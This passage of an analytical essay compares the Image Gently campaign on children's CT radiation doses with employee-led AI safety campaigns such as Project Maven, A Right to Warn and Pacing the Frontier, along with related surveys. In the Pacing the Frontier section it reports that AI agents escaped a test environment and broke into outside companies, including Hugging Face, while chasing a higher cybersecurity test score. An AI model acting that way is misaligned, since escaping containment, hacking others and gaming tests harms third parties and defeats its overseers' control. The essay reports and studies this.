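The manufacturers moved faster on ready-made settings, which they had begun supplying before the campaign. According to *CT Scans For Children* (Trombetti, 2009), GE introduced Color Coding for Kids, a guide to lower settings for children, in 2001. In a 2010 interview with Phillips and Washer, a Siemens representative said the company had supplied children's protocols for more than ten years. The campaign's influence is clearer in a later GE package, CT 4Kids, which sets the dose by the child's weight and the type of scan. AuntMinnie reported that the package incorporated Image Gently's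 recommendations.

Some scanners had children's settings years before 2008, so a lack of these settings cannot fully explain why hospitals scanned children with adult ones. Staff also had to know about the children's settings and select them.

### The overdoses of 2009 and the XR-29 standard

In October 2009 the FDA announced that one facility had given 206 patients about eight times the expected radiation dose over 18 months, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues radiation alert after CT brain perfusion overexposure*. The patients had brain perfusion scans, which track blood flow and help doctors diagnose strokes. They received 3 to 4 gray, and some lost hair or had reddened skin, so the error was visible to patients, unlike the extra radiation in a child's scan.

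MITA announced a feature called Dose Check on February 25, 2010, the day before a congressional hearing on medical radiation. AuntMinnie's *MITA unveils radiation dose warning system for CT scanners* described it as an attempt to get ahead of the issue. Hogan and Ault's *Lawmakers Investigate Medical Radiation Excesses* reports that MITA's director, Dave Fisher, told reporters the timing was unrelated to the hearing or the FDA's interest, and that the industry had been working on safety for years.

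That November the FDA sent manufacturers suggestions based on its investigation of the overdoses. In its *Letter to the Medical Imaging Technology Alliance Regarding CT Recommendations* (2010), the agency asked for an on-screen warning before any scan with a dose index of 1,000 mGy or more, clearer instructions for automatic exposure control, and full lists of recommended settings with their expected doses.

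In 2013, MITA published the XR-29 standard, which combined four features. *New Standards Combine Dose Mitigation, Reporting Features* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2013) and Radiology Business explain them.

A scanner that meets the standard has to save a structured dose report, an electronic record of the dose in a format that other software can read. Many older scanners saved only a picture of the dose screen. Structured reports make it much easier for a hospital to compare thousands of scans or send its dose data to a shared database.

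The second feature, Dose Check, compares the expected dose with a limit the hospital has chosen before the scan starts. If the dose is over the limit, the operator has to enter a name and a reason to continue, and sometimes a password. In the scans that Chu and colleagues studied, the typical displayed dose for a child's abdomen was between 2 and 11 mGy, so a child could receive many times too much without coming near the FDA's 1,000 mGy. Dose Check will flag a child's scan on adult settings only if the hospital has set a much lower limit.

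Automatic exposure control adjusts the scanner's output to the part of the body in the beam, so a thin patient gets less radiation than a large one. This partly protects a child when the technologist forgets to change the settings. But the control adjusts the dose to reach whatever image quality the hospital has chosen, and the FDA warned in its letter that using it could increase the dose if nobody checked how it was set up.

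Finally, the scanner has to come with reference protocols for both children and adults. This feature is the closest to Image Gently's original request. The technologist still has to choose the pediatric protocol, so XR-29 made child-size settings available but not automatic.

### How much the campaign contributed to XR-29

Some evidence suggests that the campaign made a real contribution. The alliance brought the manufacturers together to discuss dose displays and records 14 months before the FDA announced the overdoses. Goske publicly welcomed both Dose Check and XR-29, and XR-29's explicit mention of pediatric protocols is consistent with the campaign's requests.

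But MITA's director in 2013, Gail Rodriguez, said there were "no new features in XR-29." The standard put existing features under one label in the hope that hospitals would use them more. Children's protocols and automatic exposure control both predate Image Gently. The overdoses explain Dose Check much better than the campaign does, since Dose Check's main purpose was to stop operators from giving dangerously high doses by mistake.

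The most telling omission from XR-29's four features is a size-specific dose display. Campaigners had asked for one in Cincinnati, and physicists had published the method two years before the standard. If the campaign had been the main force behind XR-29, the standard would probably have included its first request. Most likely, Image Gently helped keep manufacturers' attention on children, while the overdoses and the prospect of regulation determined when the companies acted and what they built first.

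Toshiba and Siemens soon announced that their new CT scanners would meet the standard, but this did little for hospitals with old scanners. Radiology Business warned that upgrading an old scanner could be expensive and could void its warranty. Hospitals got a strong financial reason to comply in 2016, when Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, began paying less for scans on equipment that fell short of the standard.

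### Downloads and pledges are not doses

Image Gently's organizers said from the start that they wanted to change practice, but most of the numbers they could report early on measured interest. Protocol downloads, for example, didn't show whether radiologists had loaded the protocols onto their scanners.

Frush recognized the gap in 2009. Even if only 10 percent of the hospitals whose staff downloaded the protocols had changed what they did, he said, "this still represents a substantial change in the pattern of pediatric imaging." The 10 percent was hypothetical, and how many hospitals it represents depends on how many had staff who downloaded the protocols. It would be 940 hospitals if the 9,400 people who downloaded protocols in 2008 all worked at different ones, but only 94 if ten people had downloaded them at each hospital.

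Early signs of success are also hard to interpret. Ganesh reported in early 2009 that the campaign seemed to be working, because two of the largest US children's hospitals had done fewer CT scans over the previous two years. But the campaign launched about halfway through that period, and staff at children's hospitals already knew the most about the risks, so the decline could have begun without Image Gently. It is also little evidence of what happened at the general hospitals that the campaign most needed to reach.

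## Campaigns by AI developers since 2018: what they asked for and what followed

Most campaigns by AI developers have asked someone else to act, whereas Image Gently asked radiologists and technologists to change settings they already controlled. In 2018 the developers addressed one employer, and by 2026 they were addressing the US government.

| Campaign | Signers | Main request | Who has to act |
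|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, April 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees | Drop a military drone project and never build technology for war | Google's managers |
| Responsible AI x Biodesign, March 2024 | More than 90 scientists at launch | Buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders | The signers |
| A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence, June 2024 | 13 current and former employees of AI companies | Let staff voice concerns about risk without punishment | AI companies |
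| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Support tools for slowing AI development if necessary | The US government |

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department began Project Maven, a program that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. Google had a contract to help. Employees who objected organized inside the company, and in April 2018 they sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and to have Google publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

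The signers could refuse to work on a contract, though they couldn't cancel it. About a dozen people resigned. Nine engineers declined to build a security feature that Google needed in order to bid for more sensitive military work.

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the next year. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed uses Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This was less than the signers had asked for, because Pichai added that Google would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. But that October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles.

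The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. The protest therefore changed what Google did but probably did little to reduce the harm the signers feared.

In February 2025, six years and eight months after making its promise, Google deleted the list of AI uses it would not pursue. The Google executive James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's main AI research division, Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google's managers had written the promise, so they could withdraw it without asking the employees whose letter had prompted it.

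Staff at Google and OpenAI have since tried to address the problem that when one company refuses a contract, another can take it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a joint letter about pressure from the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department). OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement with the government that Anthropic had turned down. The signers wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand." If most people are conditional cooperators, as the laboratory experiments suggest, it helps to show each company's staff that their counterparts also object.

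### The protein designers' commitments

In July 2018, shortly after Google published its principles, more than 2,400 AI researchers pledged not to help build lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The pledge at least covered their own work, but most of them were not building weapons and could keep it without changing what they did.

Scientists who use AI to design proteins invent molecules that do not exist in nature, usually hoping to make drugs or vaccines, but the same tools might help somebody design a toxin. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington hosted a meeting on these risks in October 2023. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists in the field published a list of voluntary commitments that apply to their daily work, under the name Responsible AI x Biodesign.

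The most concrete commitment is to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for dangerous orders. A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until it is made, and to make it, a scientist normally orders DNA that encodes it. Before filling an order, a supplier that screens compares the sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens and checks who the customer is. The signers also promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, and to help improve screening.

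This is the closest that AI developers have come to Image Gently's pledge. A scientist can choose a supplier that screens without waiting for a company or a government to act, and the choice is easy because most large suppliers already do.

A technologist who lowers a dose protects the child in the scanner, but a well-meaning scientist who switches to a supplier that screens does not prevent an attack, since that scientist's orders were harmless anyway. The switch helps only by taking business away from suppliers that do not screen, which requires many customers to switch.

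Whether the commitment changed anyone's behavior is unknown. DNA suppliers keep records of their orders, so researchers could compare what signers bought before and after March 2024, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Many signers were probably already doing what they promised, since the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the suppliers' own screening group, estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the market. Any later change would also be hard to attribute to the pledge, because less than two months afterward the US government announced a similar condition for federally funded laboratories. The government has since sent that condition back for revision.

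The promise's value also depends on how well the suppliers' screening works. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could rewrite known toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and that the suppliers' software failed to flag many of them. The team worked with suppliers on a fix, which caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The signers had said they would support this kind of improvement, and it may protect more people than their choice of supplier does.

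### A Right to Warn

Most of the protein designers work at universities, where they can publish their worries, but employees of AI companies usually sign confidentiality agreements. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had also been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and said it would release people from these promises.

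Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI without signing, helped organize an open letter that June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signers argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, as The Hill reported. They asked companies for four commitments:

- to make no agreement that forbids criticism about risks
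- to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed

Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees, according to the New York Post (2024). Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI.

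The signers spoke out by signing, but only an employer can promise not to punish people for doing so. OpenAI responded to the letter by defending its safety record and did not adopt the four commitments. It had already dropped its ban on criticism, a change due more to press coverage in May than to the letter. Later in 2024, OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns. Lawmakers also took up the cause, and California law now gives some protection to whistleblowers at AI companies.

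A written policy shows what a company says it has adopted, but its practice has to be judged by how it treats employees who use the policy. OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 cast doubt on whether it follows its own policy.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

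A week later, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that the technology could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

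Signing does not commit developers to any practice, such as testing models longer, turning down certain projects or slowing their own work, so they can continue automating AI research. The signers also did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

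John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a comment beside his signature that he would like to see companies start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, "even before the USG gets involved." He also valued the statement for creating common knowledge, meaning that each signer now knows that the others are worried, and knows that the others know it too. Companies need this kind of common knowledge before they can make conditional pledges to one another.

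#### Who signed

One version of the website lists 1,171 signers, but the number kept changing. On launch day there were 1,134, of whom 267 withheld their names, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Willison's blog. At least 85 percent of those people had signed by the end of the first day, and as with the early rush for Image Gently's protocols, most of them probably already agreed with what they were signing.

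Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a count by the researcher Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees each company has on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

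The denominators are rough and include people in sales and other jobs that have little to do with building models. The share who signed was clearly higher among senior researchers. OpenAI's and Meta's chief scientists signed, and so did several of Anthropic's founders. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

The signers of the Maven letter were arguing with their chief executive, whereas Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed this statement. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The companies' endorsement made the statement safer to sign, though nearly a quarter of the launch-day signers still stayed anonymous. It also made the statement harder for politicians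 to ignore, but it meant that the campaign put very little pressure on the companies.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the statement played down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would not open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought it was about as strong as it could be without losing important signers. Image Gently made a similar compromise when it avoided criticizing hospitals, but unlike the statement, it told people exactly what to do.

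#### What followed by December 2026

Within about a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, defined pacing as controlling when AI systems above a chosen level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. They suggested that the United States could start with domestic rules instead of waiting for a treaty, and argued that this would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

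Larsen and Dean (November 2026) proposed a more specific method in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would regularly disclose how it uses its computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. Companies would then move computing power from making models more capable to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share used to make models more capable from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that capping the share used to make models more capable at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year, which they consider too short to solve the problem by itself.

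This would give AI a measure somewhat like the scanner dose index, because outsiders could collect the same audited number from every company. But it would measure how hard a company is pushing ahead, and a company could meet the cap while testing its models badly. Companies could start publishing the number voluntarily, which is roughly what Schulman asked for.

The clearest change in a company's behavior came at Anthropic. Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the outside evaluators he had promised in September had begun work by November. It is unclear how much the staff statement contributed. Amodei linked to it in his first essay, but gave two other reasons for his change of mind: how fast AI had started to improve AI, and the break-in at Hugging Face. He had also signed the statement himself, so both his signature and the evaluators may reflect what he already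 believed.

The US government has done less than the signers wanted. They said in July that companies could not solve the problem by themselves. On September 29 six companies signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The President praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing." The accord mentions possible future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start." He also credited the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

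In mid-November Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody yet knew what pacing meant or how to put it into effect. On December 2 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still asked what steps it would take. Four months is a short time for an international effort, and Image Gently's manufacturers took longer to agree on much smaller changes. But the Image Gently alliance had its protocols online from the first day, while the signers of Pacing the Frontier agreed on a goal before anyone had worked out how to pursue it.

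### What speaking up can cost

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 2, Tech Times reported that some material may have gone to an outside safety organization (*OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). A week later, the Associated Press reported both sides' accounts (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

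OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust." It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The company did not describe the violations.

Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

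Both accounts could be partly right. A company that lets in outside investigators has a legitimate interest in controlling what they receive, and an employee can break a rule about what to share while doing useful safety work. The public can't tell whether these three did, because OpenAI has not identified the material or the rule. The oversight groups that received the letter could help by examining the investigation and publishing their findings.

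Whoever is right, other employees have reason to be more careful. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An OpenAI engineer who knows about a skipped test now has to wonder which conversations with an evaluator are allowed. This matters for the plan to place evaluators inside companies, because evaluators learn a good deal from what staff are willing to tell them. OpenAI could reduce the doubt, without admitting fault, by publishing a list of what employees may share with evaluators.

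Employees who protest at work risk being fired. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted work, while the organizers said some of them had only been bystanders. The Maven signers had used only letters, refusals and resignations.

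### Leaving or staying

On October 8, 2026, about a week after news of the dismissals broke, Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He had backed the Right to Warn letter in 2024. His advice conflicts with the approach of the staff who signed Pacing the Frontier, most of whom kept their jobs.

Researchers have good reasons to leave. Skilled researchers are scarce, so each one who stays probably helps a company move faster, and a respected safety team makes the company look more responsible than it may be. Former employees can also speak with less fear, as the signatures on the Right to Warn letter suggest. Warnings from inside do not always work. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

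The case for staying at an AI company is that some safety work can only be done there. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives them access, and they rarely know when a team has skipped a test. People also listen to employees more readily than to outside critics. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that it was striking to see staff from bitterly rival companies agree. The same statement from 1,171 former employees would have been easier to dismiss as a grudge.

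Another problem with leaving is that the companies with the smallest share of worried employees would lose the smallest part of their staff and might pull ahead. By Trask's figures, if everyone who signed Pacing the Frontier resigned, Anthropic would lose about a tenth of its staff and Google about a fiftieth. Each company would also have fewer people inclined to object to a hasty release.

Employees can also move between companies. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top," in which a company adopts a careful practice and rivals have to match it to attract good people. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. As in the five-company example, the company that adopts the practice gains a better reputation, which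 here helps it recruit. However, Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits from this account, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic encourages the race to build powerful AI by taking part in it.

Staff have the most power when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days. The letter was not part of a safety campaign, and its signers had unusual advantages, including a promise of jobs at Microsoft and a large financial stake in the outcome. But it was a conditional pledge of the kind game theorists recommend, since nobody had to quit alone.

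No safety campaign has had comparable support. The 350 OpenAI employees who signed Pacing the Frontier were about one in 30 of the company's staff, and they made no threats. A small group can still have influence if the company can't easily replace its members, as when nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature. A single resignation from a large team probably changes little unless the person has something to tell the public. Employees who stay probably also change little unless they agree on a specific practice to ask for and on what they will do if the company refuses.

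## Surveys: what hospitals, doctors and AI developers say they do

In July 2008, six months after Image Gently's launch, researchers began asking trauma centers in Washington State how they scanned children's heads, and they asked again in 2012. Trauma centers are hospitals that the state has designated to treat serious injuries, from level 1, the most comprehensive, to level 5, the most basic.

Graves, Kanal and colleagues (2014) report in *Dose Reduction Efforts for Pediatric Head CT Imaging* that 61 of the 76 centers with a CT scanner gave usable answers in 2012, a response rate of 80 percent, compared with 76 percent in the first survey. The researchers asked whether each hospital had a dedicated protocol for head scans of injured children, and what settings it used. They used the settings to calculate the doses a 4.2-kilogram baby girl would receive.

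| Washington trauma centers | 2008–09 | 2012 | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a pediatric head protocol | 43 of 49 (88%) | 55 of 60 (92%) | No |
| Mean scanner dose index | 34.8 mGy | 23.1 mGy | Yes |
| Mean effective dose | 3.1 mSv | 3.0 mSv | No |
| Mean dose to the lens of the eye | 45.2 mGy | 30.3 mGy | Yes |
| Mean dose to the thyroid | 6.8 mGy | 14.7 mGy | Yes |

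In the first survey, in 2008–09, 88 percent of centers reported having a protocol, which left little room for improvement. Later answers cast some doubt on that figure. In 2012, 17 centers said they had adopted their protocol in 2010 or later, so at most 38 of the 60 centers, or 63 percent, could have had one before 2010. The two surveys did not reach exactly the same hospitals, and some centers may have given the date of a revision. Staff may also have overstated what they had in the first survey.

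The scanner dose index fell by a third, and the median fell by about as much as the mean, so a few extreme hospitals don't explain the drop. But the comparison is between 48 centers in 2012 and only 17 in the first survey, because most hospitals in that survey didn't give enough detail to calculate a dose. If those 17 were unusual, the real decline could have been much smaller. Graves and colleagues took the fuller answers in 2012 as a sign that hospitals understood the subject better, which is plausible because staff have to find their scanner settings before they can adjust them.

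Effective dose barely changed, but the thyroid dose more than doubled. The most likely reason is a shift to helical scanning, which three centers used in the first survey and 24 in the second. In a helical scan, the patient moves continuously through the beam, and the scanner has to irradiate a little more of the body than appears in the images. In a baby's head scan, that extra strip can include the neck, where the thyroid is. A hospital could therefore lower the dose figure on the scanner's screen while giving a sensitive organ more radiation.

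The differences between hospitals did not shrink much either. Among level 4 centers, the effective dose for the same baby ranged from 0.6 to 9.6 mSv in the first survey and from 0.9 to 9.2 mSv in 2012, a tenfold spread. Level 3 centers varied just as widely in 2012. Nearly all the centers said they had a pediatric protocol, so the settings in those protocols must have differed widely.

### What a yes-or-no question misses

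The national figure was almost the same. *Hospital-Level Factors Associated With Use of Pediatric Radiation Dose-Reduction Protocols* (Graves, Kanal and colleagues, 2014) reports on a questionnaire sent to 751 US hospitals between October 2012 and June 2013. The sample deliberately included extra children's hospitals. In the survey, 93 percent of hospitals said they had "a dedicated protocol for a pediatric trauma patient having a head CT scan." A hospital could truthfully say yes even if its night staff never used the protocol.

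Only 253 of the eligible hospitals (35.5 percent) replied, and hospitals without a protocol had an obvious reason not to. If 70 percent of the hospitals that didn't reply had a protocol, the true national share would be about 78 percent.

Hospitals with 50 beds or fewer were 20 percent less likely to report a protocol than those with more than 150 beds, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Teaching hospitals were 10 percent more likely than other hospitals to report one. This fits Rogers's prediction that poorly connected organizations adopt last, but only 17 hospitals in the survey lacked a protocol, so the estimates are imprecise.

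The same survey also collected doses. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the mean scanner dose index was 27.3 mGy and that 82 percent of hospitals met the American College of Radiology's accreditation levels. Children's hospitals reported an index 19 percent lower than general hospitals did, although the two groups were about equally likely to say they had a protocol, so the yes-or-no question about protocols missed a real difference between them. Hospitals with a protocol did not report significantly lower doses than hospitals without one, but so few lacked a protocol that the survey could have detected only a large difference.

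### The doctors who order the scans

Image Gently spread mainly through radiology societies, but emergency doctors order many of the scans. In spring 2015, Marin, Thomas and colleagues surveyed the doctors who run pediatric emergency medicine training programs in the United States and Canada (*Computed Tomography Risk Disclosure in the Emergency Department*, 2018). Of 126 eligible doctors, 108 replied.

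Seven years after Image Gently's launch, only 34 percent of the doctors who answered the question called themselves "very" or "highly" familiar with it. Fifty-seven percent said the same of the principle behind it, that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. Some of the others may have known the campaign slightly. But these doctors specialize in treating children and train new doctors, so other emergency doctors probably knew it less well.

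Even so, 96 percent said that technologists adjusted scanner settings for children, and the rest were unsure. The 96 percent may have been right, because a technologist can use a pediatric protocol whether or not the doctor who ordered the scan has heard of Image Gently. But emergency doctors don't normally choose the settings, so the figure mostly measures their confidence in colleagues. Marin and colleagues also warned that some doctors may have described ideal practice instead of their own.

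All but one of the doctors believed that a head CT carries some cancer risk, but they were less sure how much. When asked to compare the risk for a child aged 5 to 10 with an adult's, 29 percent correctly said the child's was about double, while 55 percent overestimated it as five times as high.

### Recent practice in Sweden and South Africa

Two surveys published in 2026 suggest that the remaining obstacles differ between countries. For *Survey of radiological optimization processes in Swedish hospitals*, Svalkvist, Hultenmo and colleagues (2026) sent questionnaires to 136 medical physicists in May 2024. Since 2018, Swedish rules have required hospitals to keep each patient's radiation dose as low as reasonably possible. The survey therefore shows the obstacles hospitals face once they have this duty, but doesn't test whether they would act voluntarily.

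The researchers received 26 replies about CT, but only 11 answered the question on pediatric protocols. Four hospitals used protocols installed by the manufacturer, five had worked on the protocols themselves, and two had done only part of that work. Eleven answers are too few to estimate national practice. The answers about obstacles are more useful. Of 24 respondents at university and county hospitals, 19 complained of too little time and only one complained that staff knew too little, so more education would probably not have helped them much.

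Buthelezi, Gumede and Ramashia (*Radiographers' Paediatric CT Radiation Dose Consideration*, 2026) surveyed radiographers, as technologists are known in South Africa, at five urban hospitals there, none of them a children's hospital. Fifty replied in April and May 2024, a response rate of 40 percent. Of these, 94 percent knew that an adult protocol gives a child a high dose, but only half said they used a pediatric protocol for every child. Another 46 percent said they used one for about 30 percent of children on average, and 4 percent said they never did. If the respondents all scan similar numbers of children, more than a third of those children do not get a pediatric protocol.

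Fifty people at five hospitals are too few to represent a country. The wording of the question may explain part of the contrast with the American surveys, because Buthelezi and colleagues asked how often each person used a pediatric protocol, which is harder to answer with a reassuring yes than whether the hospital had one. The radiographers also did not have full control, since 42 percent said that radiologists decide which protocol to use. Forty-four percent neither read nor wrote down the dose for any child, which would make it hard for them to notice a mistake.

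### Shielding: when the survey counts the wrong practice

Both American surveys also asked about shielding, in which staff lay a sheet of lead or bismuth over a sensitive organ to block X-rays, and treated it as a way to protect children. In 2012, 88 percent of Washington's trauma centers used shields for children's head scans, as did 70 percent of the hospitals in the national survey. Children's hospitals seemed to be behind, with 49 percent using shields by the raw counts, compared with 76 percent of general hospitals.

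Yet the children's hospitals reported lower doses. Graves and colleagues suspected that these hospitals used fewer shields because they had more advanced scanners. On a scanner with automatic exposure control, a shield in the beam can raise the radiation output, as a thicker patient would. One large Washington center told the researchers that it did not use shields because they would increase the dose on its scanner.

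The medical physicists' association issued its first statement on bismuth shields in CT in February 2012, two months before the second Washington survey began. The current version, AAPM (2022), accepts that these shields reduce the dose to organs near the front of the body, but advises hospitals not to use them without a clear need, because the shields waste radiation, degrade the image and have unpredictable effects when combined with automatic exposure control. This advice is relevant to the surveys because 30 of the 51 Washington centers that used shields had bismuth ones.

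Other advice covers different sets of shields. AAPM (2019) recommended ending routine shielding of the gonads or a fetus in all diagnostic X-ray imaging, including CT. The US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP, 2021) addressed only gonad shields during ordinary X-rays of the abdomen and pelvis. European societies went furthest in *European consensus on patient contact shielding* (Hiles, Gilligan and colleagues, 2021), which recommended against shielding the gonads, breasts, eyes, thyroid or a fetus, with exceptions for the thyroid in some dental imaging.

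Experts do not fully agree about shielding. *Paradigm shift in the application of patient contact shielding* (Schürmann, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that German and Nordic radiation protection bodies leave more room for shields, and that there is little clinical evidence on their risks in CT. The harm also depends on where the shield is placed. An apron over a child's gonads during a head scan is almost useless, but it is too far from the beam to raise the scanner's output. A shield over the eyes can raise it, but only 14 percent of the hospitals that used shields in the national survey mentioned the eyes. Shielding therefore probably did less harm than its popularity might suggest.

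A profession can keep a safety norm after the reasons for it are gone. In 2024, five years after physicists advised ending the routine shielding of patients' gonads, 74 percent of the South African radiographers surveyed still disagreed that leaving them unshielded was ethical.

### What AI developers say

No published survey of AI developers appears to match the Washington surveys, which had a known population, a high response rate and questions about specific settings. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of related groups or from questions about opinions and policies.

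*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) covers product managers who use generative AI. They decide what a software product should do, but they don't usually build the underlying model. About 80 percent of respondents had adopted at least one responsible practice. Only 46.9 percent protected data privacy, the most common practice. Taking a course in responsible AI, as 42.6 percent had done, also counted, so someone could qualify as an adopter without changing how they worked. One practice that interviewees did keep up produced records that a compliance team or regulator might later inspect.

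*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) provides the clearest figures on professional duty, from a survey of 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, academics and people in industry. Of these, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals may all seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. Like the emergency doctors, they mostly accepted that there was a risk without knowing the details. The survey did not cover what they did about it at work.

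*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in the AI industry, based on interviews, surveys, workshops and other methods. It found that they still had limited training, uneven support from their employers and few tools suited to their daily work. This is closer to the Swedish physicists' complaint than to simple ignorance. Many of the people studied work on fairness or privacy in ordinary products, so the findings may not apply to teams that test the most powerful models.

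#### Freedom to raise concerns

A study reported in October 2026 found that 82 percent of AI workers stay quiet about safety in meetings because they fear damaging their reputations (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). "AI workers" is a broad label, so the figure is weak evidence about engineers at the leading companies. Someone who keeps quiet in a meeting may also still go to a manager afterwards.

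Companies describe their own rules more favorably. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks whether their whistleblowing policies protect people who report a concern in good faith without being certain that anyone broke a rule. Four companies answered yes in the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The questionnaire in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 16 questions on such policies and six on outside testing before release. These questions are detailed, but they have the same weakness as asking a hospital whether it has a protocol. An engineer who has never heard of the policy, or doesn't trust it, gets little protection from it.

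The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, says it has evidence that many employees do not know or understand their employer's policy. AIWI and Coventry University have also developed a survey of AI company staff. AIWI uses the results for its own strategy and research and does not compare companies. This may make people more willing to answer honestly, but it won't help the public tell a good employer from a bad one.

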